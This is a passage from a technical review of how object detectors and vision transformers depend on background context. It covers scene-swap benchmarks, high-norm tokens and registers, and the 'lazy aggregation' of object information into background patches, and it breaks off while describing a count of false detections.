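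Outside pixels belong to most sufficient sets, yet changing them rarely removes a detection, because a pixel can be part of a sufficient set without being necessary. Suppose the speed-limit sign scores 0.25 when the rest of the image is masked, and 0.31 when part of its pole is also visible. With a threshold of 0.3, the search has to include the pole. In the full photograph, where the sign scores 0.9, blurring the pole might lower the score only to 0.88, because the road, the kerb and the other signs also support the detection. A small change also leaves much of the information in the pixels intact, so these rates are probably lower than they would be if the changes removed the pixels altogether.

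The result also depends on the masking value, the colour or pattern that replaces the hidden pixels. A black tyre on a black mask has no visible outline, so the search may need to add some road around the tyre to restore its edge. With a white mask, the same tyre might be recognisable by itself. Researchers choose a masking value they consider neutral, but no value is equally neutral for every object, and a different one could change whether some sets fall inside the box.

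The tightness of the box also matters, because the study used the detector's predicted box instead of the object's true outline. Suppose a sign measures 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box, centred on it, measures 96 by 96. The IoU is 0.92, an excellent match, but 784 of the sign's pixels lie outside the box. If the sufficient set includes any of them, the study counts the case as reliance on pixels outside the box, even though they belong to the sign. A fairer count would use the object's exact outline and leave out a narrow band around it. The 62% to 75% range is therefore better read as how often the sufficient set extends outside the predicted box than as how often detectors need the wider scene.

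### Putting the same object in a different scene

Testing the effect of the wider scene directly requires replacing that scene. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, June 2026) introduces a benchmark that does this with objects from COCO. A program cuts an object out along its annotated outline and pastes it into a photograph from Places365, a collection sorted into 365 kinds of scene. The researchers ran five detectors on the resulting images: Faster R-CNN, YOLO26 and three transformer detectors, Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE.

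The benchmark measures how well an object fits a scene by normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For an object class $o$ and a kind of scene $p$,

$$\text{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

where $P(o)$ is the fraction of photographs that contain the object, $P(p)$ the fraction that show the scene, and $P(o,p)$ the fraction that do both. The top of the formula compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent. The bottom scales the result to between −1, for pairs that never occur together, and 1, for pairs that always do.

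For example, suppose 10% of all photographs contain a bus, 1% show a bus station and 0.5% show both. If buses and bus stations appeared independently, 0.1% of photographs (0.1 × 0.01) would show both, and the NPMI would be zero. The actual share is five times that, so the NPMI is $\log_2 5$ divided by $-\log_2 0.005$, or 2.32 / 7.64, which is about 0.30.

Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated these fractions by running another detector, YOLO-World, on about 1.8 million photographs. Pizza had an NPMI of 0.87 with pizzerias, about zero with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens. They also calculated NPMI from the outputs of each of the five detectors, and these values correlated with the original ones at 0.68 to 0.78. NPMI therefore doesn't depend much on which detector is used, although all these detectors might share some errors.

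In their main test, they took 1,079 photographs, each with a single labelled object from one of 30 classes, and pasted each object into 30 scenes of varying compatibility. The table shows the average changes from the original photographs at a confidence threshold of 0.25. The last column is the average AP in the new scenes divided by the original AP.

| Detector | False negatives | False positives | All reported boxes | Relative AP |
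|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% | 0.81 |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% | 0.87 |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% | 0.89 |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% | 0.78 |
| YOLO26 | +159% | −48% | −36% | 0.93 |

All five missed far more objects in the new scenes. The percentages are relative to each detector's original misses, so they exaggerate differences between detectors with different original miss rates. For example, a 227% increase would take a detector from 5 misses per 100 objects to about 16, while a 90% increase would take another from 15 to about 29, a larger absolute increase.

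Much of this does not show up in AP. YOLO26 missed more than twice as many objects as before, but its AP fell by only 7% on average because it also produced fewer false positives, and the higher precision partly offset the lost recall.

The drop in false positives could be due to the choice of scenes alone, so it doesn't show that the detectors became better at rejecting background regions. Zlotnikov and colleagues selected scenes with no detectable objects, so that any detection would come from the pasted object. These scenes contain few look-alikes or unlabelled objects, while COCO photographs often contain both. This difference could also explain part of the fall in the number of reported boxes. The increase in misses is better evidence that the detectors depend on the scene, because the benchmark counts misses on the same objects before and after the change.

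In a second test, on 4,952 photographs that could contain several labelled objects, the program followed one randomly chosen object in each. Misses rose by only 24% to 72%. The neighbouring objects may have helped by supplying some of the usual context. Objects in crowded photographs may also be small or partly hidden more often. The detectors would then have missed more of them to begin with, and the same number of extra misses would be a smaller percentage increase.

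### Lost candidates and lost confidence

A detector can miss an object by giving a well-placed box too low a score or by returning no well-placed box at all. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried to separate these causes with two measures. One is the fraction of objects for which the detector returns at least one box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a score of at least 0.01, which is far below the normal threshold. The other is the average score of the best such box, counting only objects that have one both before and after the change. The table divides the object-scene pairs from the second test into fifths by compatibility.

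| Compatibility (NPMI) | Objects with a candidate box | Score of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In the least compatible scenes, more than a fifth of the candidates disappeared, while the scores of the rest hardly changed. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects, so an operator who moves a detector to an unfamiliar place can't make up for most of the losses this way.

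Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that an unfamiliar scene stops detectors from forming candidates but has little effect on their confidence. The measurements don't fully support this distinction, because a box counts as a candidate only if it scores at least 0.01. If the score of a box on the speed-limit sign drops from 0.80 to 0.005, the benchmark records a lost candidate and no loss of confidence. The average score also leaves out every object whose candidate disappeared. If the scores of 22 out of 100 boxes drop from 0.80 to below 0.01 and the other 78 stay at 0.80, the average in the second column doesn't change.

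The detector may still produce the lost candidates, but its classifier may score them as background. Miller and colleagues found that this causes most misses on ordinary COCO photographs. The benchmark does show that some objects vanish almost completely from the output while most keep nearly their full score.

### Why the most compatible scenes were not the best

The detectors did best at middling compatibility, where object and scene occur together about as often as chance predicts, or slightly less often. If they simply added up evidence from the object and the scene, they would do best in the most compatible scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns of lighting, size and position in familiar scenes. A bus pasted at the wrong height in a bus station would break these patterns, but the detector would have learned no such patterns for a less familiar scene.

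The way they selected the scenes may also contribute. Photographs of bus stations usually contain buses, people or benches, but the program used only photographs without detectable objects, so for highly compatible pairs it chose scenes that lacked their usual contents. An empty bus station may look less like the training photographs of buses than its NPMI suggests.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also tested the detectors on the original COCO photographs to see whether the pattern depended on editing. A separate classifier labelled the scene in each photograph, giving 36,335 pairs of objects and scenes, which they again divided into fifths by compatibility. All five detectors did best in the middle fifth. In the least compatible fifth, AP was 23% to 35% lower than in the middle and misses were 29% to 66% higher. In the most compatible fifth, AP was 6% to 14% lower than in the middle and misses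 were 8% to 23% higher.

These photographs contain no pasted objects, so pasting artefacts can't explain the pattern. But the test no longer compares copies of the same object. Objects in unlikely scenes may be smaller, darker or more often hidden, and some classes that are hard to detect in any setting may be concentrated at one end of the scale. The tests on pasted images and original photographs have different weaknesses, yet both show the largest loss in the least compatible scenes, so that result is fairly secure. Both also show the smaller loss in the most compatible scenes, but its cause is less clear.

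### Pasting, turning and shrinking

A pasted object can have a visible seam, the wrong lighting or shadows that fall in the wrong direction. The program trims one pixel from the object's edge, softens the outline, adjusts the brightness by up to 15% and blurs it slightly. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with five settings, from plain pasting to heavy blending. The size of the losses varied, but their relation to compatibility stayed much the same.

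The table of candidates is further evidence against pasting as the main cause. Every image in it went through the same program, yet only 3.6% of candidates disappeared in the middle fifth, compared with 22.5% in the least compatible fifth. If pasting did equal damage everywhere, it could explain the loss of at most 3.6% of candidates in any fifth. The damage may not be equal, though, because an object from a dim room probably looks more out of place on a snowfield than in another room, and the brightness adjustment is too small to correct this. A useful control would be to cut each object out and paste it back into its own photograph.

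The size of the average loss is less certain than its pattern. Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted scenes by a deliberately meaningless measure: how similar the names of the object and scene are in spelling. Compatibility then no longer mattered, as expected, but misses still rose by 40% to 126%. When they instead used how often the object and scene occur together in COCO's captions, misses changed by between −15% and +23%, and three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than in the original photographs. The increase of 90% to 227% therefore depends heavily on the choice of scenes and isn't a general estimate of how a change of scene affects misses.

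Plain backgrounds were less harmful. With all labelled objects left in place, misses rose by an average of 13% on a solid colour, 20% on a smooth gradient and 32% on soft, cloud-like noise. On solid colours, YOLO26 missed slightly fewer objects than in the original photographs. This suggests that missing context is not the only problem, because a solid colour provides no context and yet was among the least harmful backgrounds. A natural scene can also reduce the object's influence on the score, much as random clothing lowered accuracy more than black quadrants did in the small networks of Kayhan and van Gemert.

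The benchmark also includes edits in which the program turns, shrinks, enlarges or moves one object, fills the hole behind it and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. Zlotnikov and colleagues describe all of these as changes of context, but most also change the object. Shrinking the object increased misses by an average of 106%, but it also removes detail from the object. Enlarging the object makes its size just as unusual for the scene, yet it reduced misses by 8.5%.

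Rotation increased misses by 94%, but a sideways dog is hard to recognise in any setting. The detectors did badly at 45 and 90 degrees and partly recovered at 180. An upside-down dog fits its surroundings no better than a sideways one, so the recovery is probably due to shape, since an upside-down object keeps its vertical and horizontal lines and its proportions.

Moving an object sideways or up and down is the cleanest of these tests, because the object keeps its appearance and size. Misses rose by 16% on average, with almost no change for YOLO26 and a 41% rise for Faster R-CNN. The test covers only 1,355 photographs that had enough free space to move the object. Because the object stays in the same general scene, the test measures dependence on position and immediate surroundings more than on the kind of place. YOLO26 was almost unaffected here but missed many more objects in new scenes,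 which suggests that a detector can tolerate an unusual position and still depend on the scene. Retraining YOLO26 with some of these altered images reduced its misses, so this dependence isn't determined by the detector's design alone.

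## How vision transformers store image information in background patches

A detector's features for a speed-limit sign can contain information about the road around it. In a vision transformer, information also moves from the sign to the background, so the vector for a patch of sky can indicate a sign elsewhere in the photograph. A heatmap of such a network may therefore be bright over the sky even if replacing the sky would not change the prediction.

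Besides the patch tokens for the small squares of the image, most vision transformers have one extra vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), which belongs to no part of the image. It passes through the same layers as the patch tokens, and its final value is the network's summary of the whole image. In each self-attention layer, every token draws on all the others. Leaving out some further processing, a layer updates the CLS token to

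$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i + o_{\text{prev}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value vector, the information that token $i$ passes on, and $a_i$ is its attention weight. The last term is the CLS token's content from the previous layer, which a skip connection adds back. Patch tokens change in the same way, so a token over the sky can take in information about the sign in one layer.

### High-norm tokens and registers

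In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed bright spots in maps of the CLS token's attention weights, often on plain background. The spots came from a few patch tokens whose vectors had a very large norm (length). In the largest version of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on unlabelled photographs, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.4% exceeded 150. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, on patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours. They appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

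Darcet and colleagues tested what the tokens contained by training linear models to make predictions from a single token. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Prediction from one token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet class of the image | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |

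High-norm tokens hold less information about their own patch than other tokens do, and more about the whole image. In aircraft classification, their accuracy came close to the CLS token's 87.3%. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large networks learn to recognise patches with little useful content and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

Their remedy was to add a few registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and that the network discards at the end. In networks trained with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. In one test, a single register predicted the type of aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, about as well as the high-norm patches in a network without registers (73.3%). The network was therefore still storing information about the image, but in the register instead of in the patches.

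Registers also helped LOST, a method that locates objects without labels by comparing patch features, when it used features from DINOv2. The share of Pascal VOC 2007 images in which LOST located an object correctly rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. This was still below the 61.9% reported for the older DINO, which has no high-norm tokens. With OpenCLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, registers lowered the share slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

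### Moving the storage elsewhere

A network that stores information in a token over the sky might depend on the sky itself, or it might only be using a convenient place. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that a small set of "register neurons" determines where high-norm tokens appear. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one layer had consistently high activations on these tokens. Jiang and colleagues copied each register neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high-norm token then appeared at the chosen patch, and they could arrange several of these tokens in the shape of a heart.

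They could also move it to a blank token outside the image without retraining. OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%, and LOST's result with DINOv2 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% for a model with trained registers. When they set the register neurons to zero everywhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy dropped by about 20%. The network therefore needs high-norm tokens somewhere, but not on a particular piece of background. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) supports this. It found two or three such tokens in a typical image, and when the researchers masked them, other tokens took over their role.

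Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a high-norm token keeps the information about its own patch. CLIP, the original version of OpenCLIP, can misclassify an object when the name of another object is written on it. This attack succeeded in 50.5% of cases. When the researchers moved the high-norm tokens onto the written words, it succeeded in only 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the words in the image (7.6%). A token used for storage evidently loses most of the information about its own patch. A high-norm token over the sky is therefore a sign that the network has largely discarded the information in that patch, even though the bright spot seems to indicate the opposite.

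### Clean maps can mislead too

Registers make attention maps look cleaner, with bright areas on objects instead of scattered spots. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, asked whether these cleaner maps also show where the CLS token gets its information. In four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, they restricted the last attention layer so that the CLS token could draw only on patch tokens or only on registers. They then compared how a set of images was arranged, relative to one another, in the restricted and normal outputs.

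In the two smaller models (21 and 86 million parameters), the patch tokens alone reproduced the normal arrangement almost perfectly. They did not in the largest model (1.1 billion parameters), where the registers alone came closer. For one photograph, the output from the patch tokens had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the full output, so the two were unrelated despite a clean picture. The largest DINOv2 without registers had a similar problem because most of its final CLS token came through the skip connection from earlier layers.

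The information in the registers came from the image's patches, so the pixels still determine the output. But the network gathered that information in earlier layers, so a map of the last layer can't show which pixels it came from.

Some large attention weights also carry almost no information. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it attracts a large share of the attention whatever the image contains. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sinks in vision transformers are typically background patches with little information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks with very short value vectors from sinks that broadcast a strong signal to other tokens. Sinks of the first kind contribute little despite their large weights. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector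 of length 1. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) removed sinks from models that answer questions about images. In models with full attention, the attention map changed but the answers stayed nearly the same.

### Differences between architectures

Much of this research used only one or two networks. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments of Darcet and colleagues on more networks. They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 but also found high-norm tokens in some small networks, so size alone doesn't explain them. They also found bright spots in attention maps at tokens with ordinary norms, so a bright spot doesn't always indicate a high-norm token.

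The largest differences were in Swin and PVT, transformers that shrink their feature maps in stages, as convolutional backbones do. The table shows how well a single token predicted the ImageNet class of the whole image.

| Network | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| Swin, small | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT, b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

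High-norm tokens did almost no better than ordinary tokens in Swin, and they did worse in PVT. Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the top 2% of tokens in every network as "high-norm", so some tokens qualify even if none has an unusually high norm. But PVT-b2 did have a separate group of high-norm tokens, so the definition can't explain its result. Plain vision transformers therefore commonly store whole-image information in high-norm background tokens, but this is not a general property of attention.

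### Patch score and point-in-box score

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high-norm tokens are only one symptom of a wider tendency. To look for it in any network, they compare each patch token $x_i$ with the CLS token $c$ by cosine similarity, which they call the patch score:

$$S_i = \frac{x_i\cdot c}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The score is high if the two vectors point in a similar direction, whatever their lengths. For convolutional networks, which have no CLS token, $c$ is the average of all cells in the last feature map. The point-in-box score is the percentage of images in which the patch with the highest patch score lies inside the object's annotated box. Shi and colleagues calculated it on ImageNet photographs with a single annotated object.

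| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
| No labels (DINO) | 71.1 | 45.3 | not given |

Registers removed the high-norm tokens but did not raise the point-in-box score. DINO's transformer scored low even though it never had high-norm tokens. High norms therefore can't be why background patches resemble the CLS token.

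The size of the gap between ResNet and the transformers is harder to interpret because an object that fills many similar cells pulls ResNet's average towards itself, while a transformer's CLS token can develop separately from the patches. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) also found that normalisation layers push the CLS and patch tokens apart in some models and leave them nearly unrelated in others. The point-in-box score partly avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of patches within each image. Its chance level depends on the object's size, as it does for an attribution share. If the boxes covered 40% of the image on average, a score of 42.7 would be close to random.

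### The masking test

Shi and colleagues then tested whether a classifier needs the patches with the highest scores. They ranked the patches of each image by score, masked some of them in the input and ran the classifier again. Masking more than half of the patches, highest scores first, did not reduce accuracy and in one case raised it by 1.2%. Masking the lowest-scoring patches instead reduced accuracy sharply, by up to 60% when they masked 70% of the image.

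The highest-scoring patches, whose tokens were most similar to the network's summary of the image, were mostly background, and the object's patches tended to score low. The network did not need the pixels in the high-scoring patches. Shi and colleagues conclude that information about the object has spread into the background tokens. Karjauv's experiment with Swin also suggests this, since covering the object removed its class from most of the background cells that had predicted it.

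Two different situations can therefore make a background patch bright on such a map:

- Information about the object has moved into a background token. The token over the sky indicates "sign" because attention copied this information from the sign. Replacing the sky with a wall would leave the prediction unchanged, since the network could store the information in the token over the wall.
- The prediction depends on background pixels. The network uses the road as evidence for a sign, so replacing the road with a warehouse floor lowers the sign's score.

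Background leakage here means dependence on background pixels, and only this kind of dependence can involve a spurious correlation. A patch-score map can't distinguish it from dependence on image information stored in background patches, because the map compares tokens after the layers have mixed them. A bright background in such a map is therefore weak evidence of a spurious correlation unless an edit to the pixels confirms it.

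The map can also mislead in the other direction. If attention can carry information from the sign to the sky, it can also carry it from the road to the sign. The sign's tokens might then be the brightest in the image even though their content depends heavily on the road. A high point-in-box score therefore does not prove that a network doesn't rely on the object's surroundings.

The masking test doesn't prove independence either. It measures average accuracy, and a classifier can keep giving the right answer while its confidence drops. A few classes that depend on their setting, such as Karjauv's basketballs, could also lose accuracy without much effect on an average over 1,000 classes. And the low-scoring patches that remained visible may have included some useful background. The test does show that this classifier doesn't generally need the pixels under its highest-scoring patches.

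### In what sense this is a shortcut

Shi and colleagues call the tendency "lazy aggregation" and say that vision transformers use irrelevant background patches as "shortcuts" to represent the image. In research on spurious correlations, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, such as the watermark on the dog photographs of Clark and colleagues. Masking the background patches did not reduce accuracy. It should have if they were shortcuts of this kind, because ImageNet's test photographs contain largely the same correlations as its training photographs.

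The word "shortcut" fits better as a description of how the network routes information. Training on whole-image labels requires the CLS token to be correct but places no requirement on any individual patch token. Spreading the object's class over many background tokens may be an easy way to get it into the CLS token, and the loss does not discourage this.

The masking test is evidence against reliance on background pixels. It supports the paper's other claim, that information from the object spreads into the background. But the paper also says the network encodes the image's content "via background evidence" and cites the test as support for this reliance.

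The transformer's point-in-box score stayed between about 0.42 and 0.44 throughout training while its accuracy rose. Shi and colleagues infer that lazy aggregation begins at the start of training. But an untrained network should rank patches roughly at random, so a flat score near the chance level could also mean that the network never learned to align its CLS token with the object.

### Two suspected causes

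Shi and colleagues attribute lazy aggregation to labels that describe only the whole image and to attention that connects every pair of patches. They tested each cause by changing the network.

For the first test, they trained a base-size transformer on patches of 28 by 28 pixels instead of 16 by 16, which reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10%. The point-in-box score rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. This supports the idea that having many background tokens contributes to the problem. It is weaker evidence about the labels, because they were the same in both cases. A direct test of the labels' effect would keep the patch size the same and add labels for individual regions.

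The second test used a different, smaller transformer and limited attention to small windows of neighbouring patches.

| Layers with windowed attention | Accuracy | Point-in-box score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1 |
| Four layers | 71.7% | 52.1 |
| All layers | 63.9% | 59.8 |

When attention was limited to nearby patches, the highest-scoring patch lay on the object more often. This fits the idea that long-range attention spreads the object's information across the image. The network without long-range attention also lost 8.4 points of accuracy, which shows that such attention is useful. Limiting attention in only four layers reduced accuracy only slightly, but it also did little to increase how often the highest-scoring patch lay on the object.

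*Beyond Classification* (2026), a paper on medical images, argues mathematically that training a simplified attention layer with image-level labels easily leads it to use background patches as registers. The argument assumes that background patches are almost identical across images, while object patches vary widely. This assumption may be reasonable for the dark border of a medical scan, but it fits city streets poorly.

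### LaSt-ViT

The fix that Shi and colleagues propose, LaSt-ViT (for "LazyStrike"), changes how the network forms its CLS vector during training. It selects patches separately for each channel, meaning each of the numbers that make up a token:

1. It smooths each patch token along its channels, by taking a Fourier transform, reducing the high frequencies and transforming back.
2. It gives each channel of each patch a stability score, $\hat{x}/(|\hat{x}-x|+\varepsilon)$, where $x$ is the original value, $\hat{x}$ the smoothed one and $\varepsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero.
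3. For each channel, it finds the $K$ patches with the highest stability and averages their original values.

The reasoning is that an object's tokens vary less from channel to channel than background tokens do. This is not obvious, because the order of channels in a transformer is arbitrary, although training with this method could give it meaning. The score also favours large positive values, since $\hat{x}$ is the numerator, so it is similar to max-pooling, which takes the highest value in each channel.

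Shi and colleagues compared the two in a network trained on captions. The segmentation score in the table is the average IoU between the predicted and annotated regions on Pascal VOC.

| How the network forms its CLS vector | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling (the usual method) | 55.8% | 10.7 |
| Max-pooling | 53.1% | 71.9 |
| LaSt-ViT, 98 of 196 patches | 56.2% | 75.9 |
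| LaSt-ViT, all 196 patches | 55.3% | 13.5 |

Most of the gain on this dataset comes from selecting some patches instead of using all of them. The stability score improves segmentation by a few more points and avoids max-pooling's loss of accuracy. Its advantage over max-pooling was larger on COCO, where it reached 18.0 compared with 12.2.

LaSt-ViT raised the point-in-box score from 42.7 to 55.1 with class-label training, from 39.8 to 50.1 with caption training, and from 44.5 to 69.7 with DINO. Only the DINO score came close to that of the corresponding ResNet. LaSt-ViT also eliminated high-norm tokens without using registers. In object discovery, DINO with LaSt-ViT correctly located an object in 64.4% of VOC 2007 images, compared with 61.9% for LOST, and ran nearly twice as fast.

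LaSt-ViT's largest gains in detection were on open-vocabulary tasks, in which a detector must also find classes that had no annotated boxes in training. The detector tested, F-ViT, uses a frozen CLIP backbone, so training on boxes doesn't change the patch tokens. It identifies an object partly by comparing the features in the object's region with a text description. On COCO classes without training boxes, LaSt-ViT raised AP at an IoU of 0.5 from 17.5 to 33.3 with the base-size backbone and from 24.7 to 39.1 with the large one. Such a detector clearly benefits when patch features describe what is at their location. But these benchmarks don't test whether LaSt-ViT makes a detector less dependent on the scene.

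### Detectors trained with boxes

Most of these findings come from networks trained on whole images, and it is uncertain how far they apply to detectors whose backbones also train on boxes. Box annotations add local supervision that image labels lack, because the loss penalises a sign reported over the sky. This should discourage lazy aggregation where it affects the output, but the sky's token can still contain information about the sign as long as later layers don't turn it into a false detection. None of the experiments described here compares patch scores before and after training on boxes, and many detectors lack the CLS token needed to calculate them.

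Detectors can work well with features that contain such tokens. In the vision transformer of *Perception Encoder* (2025), several background tokens begin to collect information about the whole image at layer 33. The best features for detection came from around layer 40, while the best for tracking, which depends on matching exact locations, came from around layer 30. The paper concludes that these tokens are not necessarily harmful. *DINOv3* (2025) reports state-of-the-art detection on COCO by training only a small detector on top of a frozen backbone that was trained without labels, so a backbone does not need training on boxes to be useful for detection.

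Some current detectors start from the same family of networks that Darcet and colleagues studied. *RF-DETR* (2025) describes a real-time detector with a DINOv2 backbone. Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in DINOv2 models with at least 300 million parameters, and even the 2XL version of RF-DETR has only 124 million in total. RF-DETR is therefore unlikely to have inherited those tokens, though it may have inherited lazy aggregation, which also occurs without them. In the tests of Zlotnikov and colleagues, RF-DETR lost more AP in new scenes than the other four detectors. This loss cannot be attributed to the backbone, because the five detectors differ in too many other ways. Storing information in background tokens also would not by itself make a detector depend on the scene.

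## How non-target objects cause false detections and misses

Street photographs contain many objects that a sign detector has no class for. The detector can report such an object as a sign, which is a failure of region rejection, or the object can change the scores of signs elsewhere in the picture, which is a failure of independence. Incomplete labels cause a related problem, because training treats any sign the annotators overlooked as background.

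### An elephant in the living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant from one COCO photograph into another of a living room, and ran Faster R-CNN with the elephant in different positions. In many positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it reported a chair there instead. Detections of other objects changed too, including some that the elephant did not overlap. Depending on where the elephant stood, the detector stopped detecting a cup or a book, or relabeled a chair as a couch.

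They did the same with random pairs of photographs and five detectors, trying about a thousand positions in a typical photograph. They ranked the results by how many new classes appeared in the output and published examples from a few photographs. These examples show how large the errors can get, but not how common they are.

To estimate how often pasted objects change the other detections, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 photographs and compared the boxes before and after. They paired each old box with a new one of the same class, added up the overlaps and divided by the number of boxes in the longer list, leaving out the pasted object. If a photograph has four detections and one disappears while the others stay the same, it scores 0.75. The table gives the percentage of positions that scored below each threshold.

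| Threshold | All positions | Pasted object covers no detected object |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.7 | 31.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.95 | 53.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.99 | 75.6% | 22.4% |

Covering part of an object often causes misses, so the last column, which covers cases without overlap, is better evidence that an object can affect detections at a distance. A threshold of 0.5 is lenient because the loss of one object in four is not counted. At 0.95, the loss of one object is counted in any photograph with fewer than 20 detections, but so are slight shifts of several boxes. The rate at which distant objects vanish or change class is therefore probably below 9%. It could be higher if the percentages in this column are fractions of all positions rather than only those without overlap, but the paper is unclear on this.

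Several mechanisms could produce these changes. Pasting leaves unnatural edges, and the detector may never have seen elephants and books together. Non-maximum suppression can also spread the effect to other boxes. If the elephant hides part of a couch and the couch's box disappears, a neighbouring box that it had suppressed can return and suppress another. But non-maximum suppression doesn't change any scores, so it is a poor explanation for a chair being relabelled as a couch.

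The errors also appeared when Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object to another place in its own photograph, so unfamiliar combinations of classes can't be the only cause. For example, the detector reported a copied cow's foot as a remote control when the foot was near a television.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that these errors occur mainly because detectors mix features from different parts of the image. In one photograph, YOLOv3 reported a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the box did not correct the error. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the detector reported a cat. Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog". This is only one photograph, and noise is an unrealistic background, but pixels inside and outside the box clearly affected the predicted class.

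These detectors are at least eight years old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The 2026 benchmark by Zlotnikov and colleagues covers newer detectors, but its main test measures how a scene affects a pasted object, not how the pasted object affects its neighbours. In 2025, Jamali and colleagues still listed out-of-context objects among the challenges for detectors.

### Patterns that remove distant detections

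A pattern designed to disrupt detection can affect distant targets much more reliably than an ordinary object does. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) placed such a pattern in a corner of Pascal VOC photographs. It covered less than 6% of the image and never overlapped a target of the class under test, yet YOLOv2's mAP fell from 76.0 to 55.4. These figures exclude false alarms at the pattern itself, so such false alarms cannot explain the drop.

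A white square, random noise or an ordinary object in the same corner left mAP between 75.9 and 76.3, so covering part of the background or adding something strange to it is not enough to lower mAP much. The result with the ordinary object suggests that an unrelated object far from the targets has little effect on average, but an average can hide occasional losses like those in the living room with the elephant.

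AP fell by about 35 points for trains and aeroplanes but only 5 for dining tables. Using one pattern per class also worked on photographs that weren't used to design the pattern, reducing mAP from 76.9 to 56.2. In street photographs from the KITTI driving dataset, such patterns reduced AP from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

Saha and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on large receptive fields by training a version of YOLOv2 whose later layers could not combine neighbouring cells. Its mAP was 59.6 with or without the pattern. This is strong evidence that the pattern acts through the receptive field, although the narrower field made the detector much less accurate on ordinary photographs.

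These results describe a worst case. They show that changing only background pixels can make a detector miss the target, but they don't show that natural backgrounds contain patterns with the same effect.

### Why an unfamiliar object can pass as a target

A detector learns what "no object" looks like only from the background in its training photographs. Suppose a simple sign detector gives a region 4 points for a round shape and 4 for a red rim, subtracts 6 from the total, and converts the result to a probability. A wheel is round but has no red rim, so its result is −2, which converts to a probability of 0.12. A speed-limit sign has both features, so its result is 2, which converts to 0.88.

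A round mirror with a red frame also scores 0.88. If the training photographs contained no such mirrors, the loss never penalized a high score for one. A detector that also checked for a number inside the rim would reject the mirror, but it might do hardly any better on the training photographs, so training would favor it only slightly.

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, similarly explain that training sets the boundary between objects and background where there are examples, but leaves the detector's scores for unfamiliar content unconstrained. These scores can still be low. RetinaNet, for example, starts training with a low score for every box, and an object that has nothing in common with a target may well keep its low score. The risk of a false detection should be greatest for objects that share features with a target but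 never appeared in training as background.

### Counting the false detections

He et al. call these false detections "hallucinations". To count them, they collected two sets of 1,000 photographs that should contain no targets. The "near" set shows objects that resemble target classes, and the "far" set shows clearly different objects or backgrounds with no recognisable object. They tested two versions of YOLOv10, one trained on Pascal VOC and the other on the driving dataset BDD-100K, and counted every box with a confidence of at least 0.25 as a false detection.

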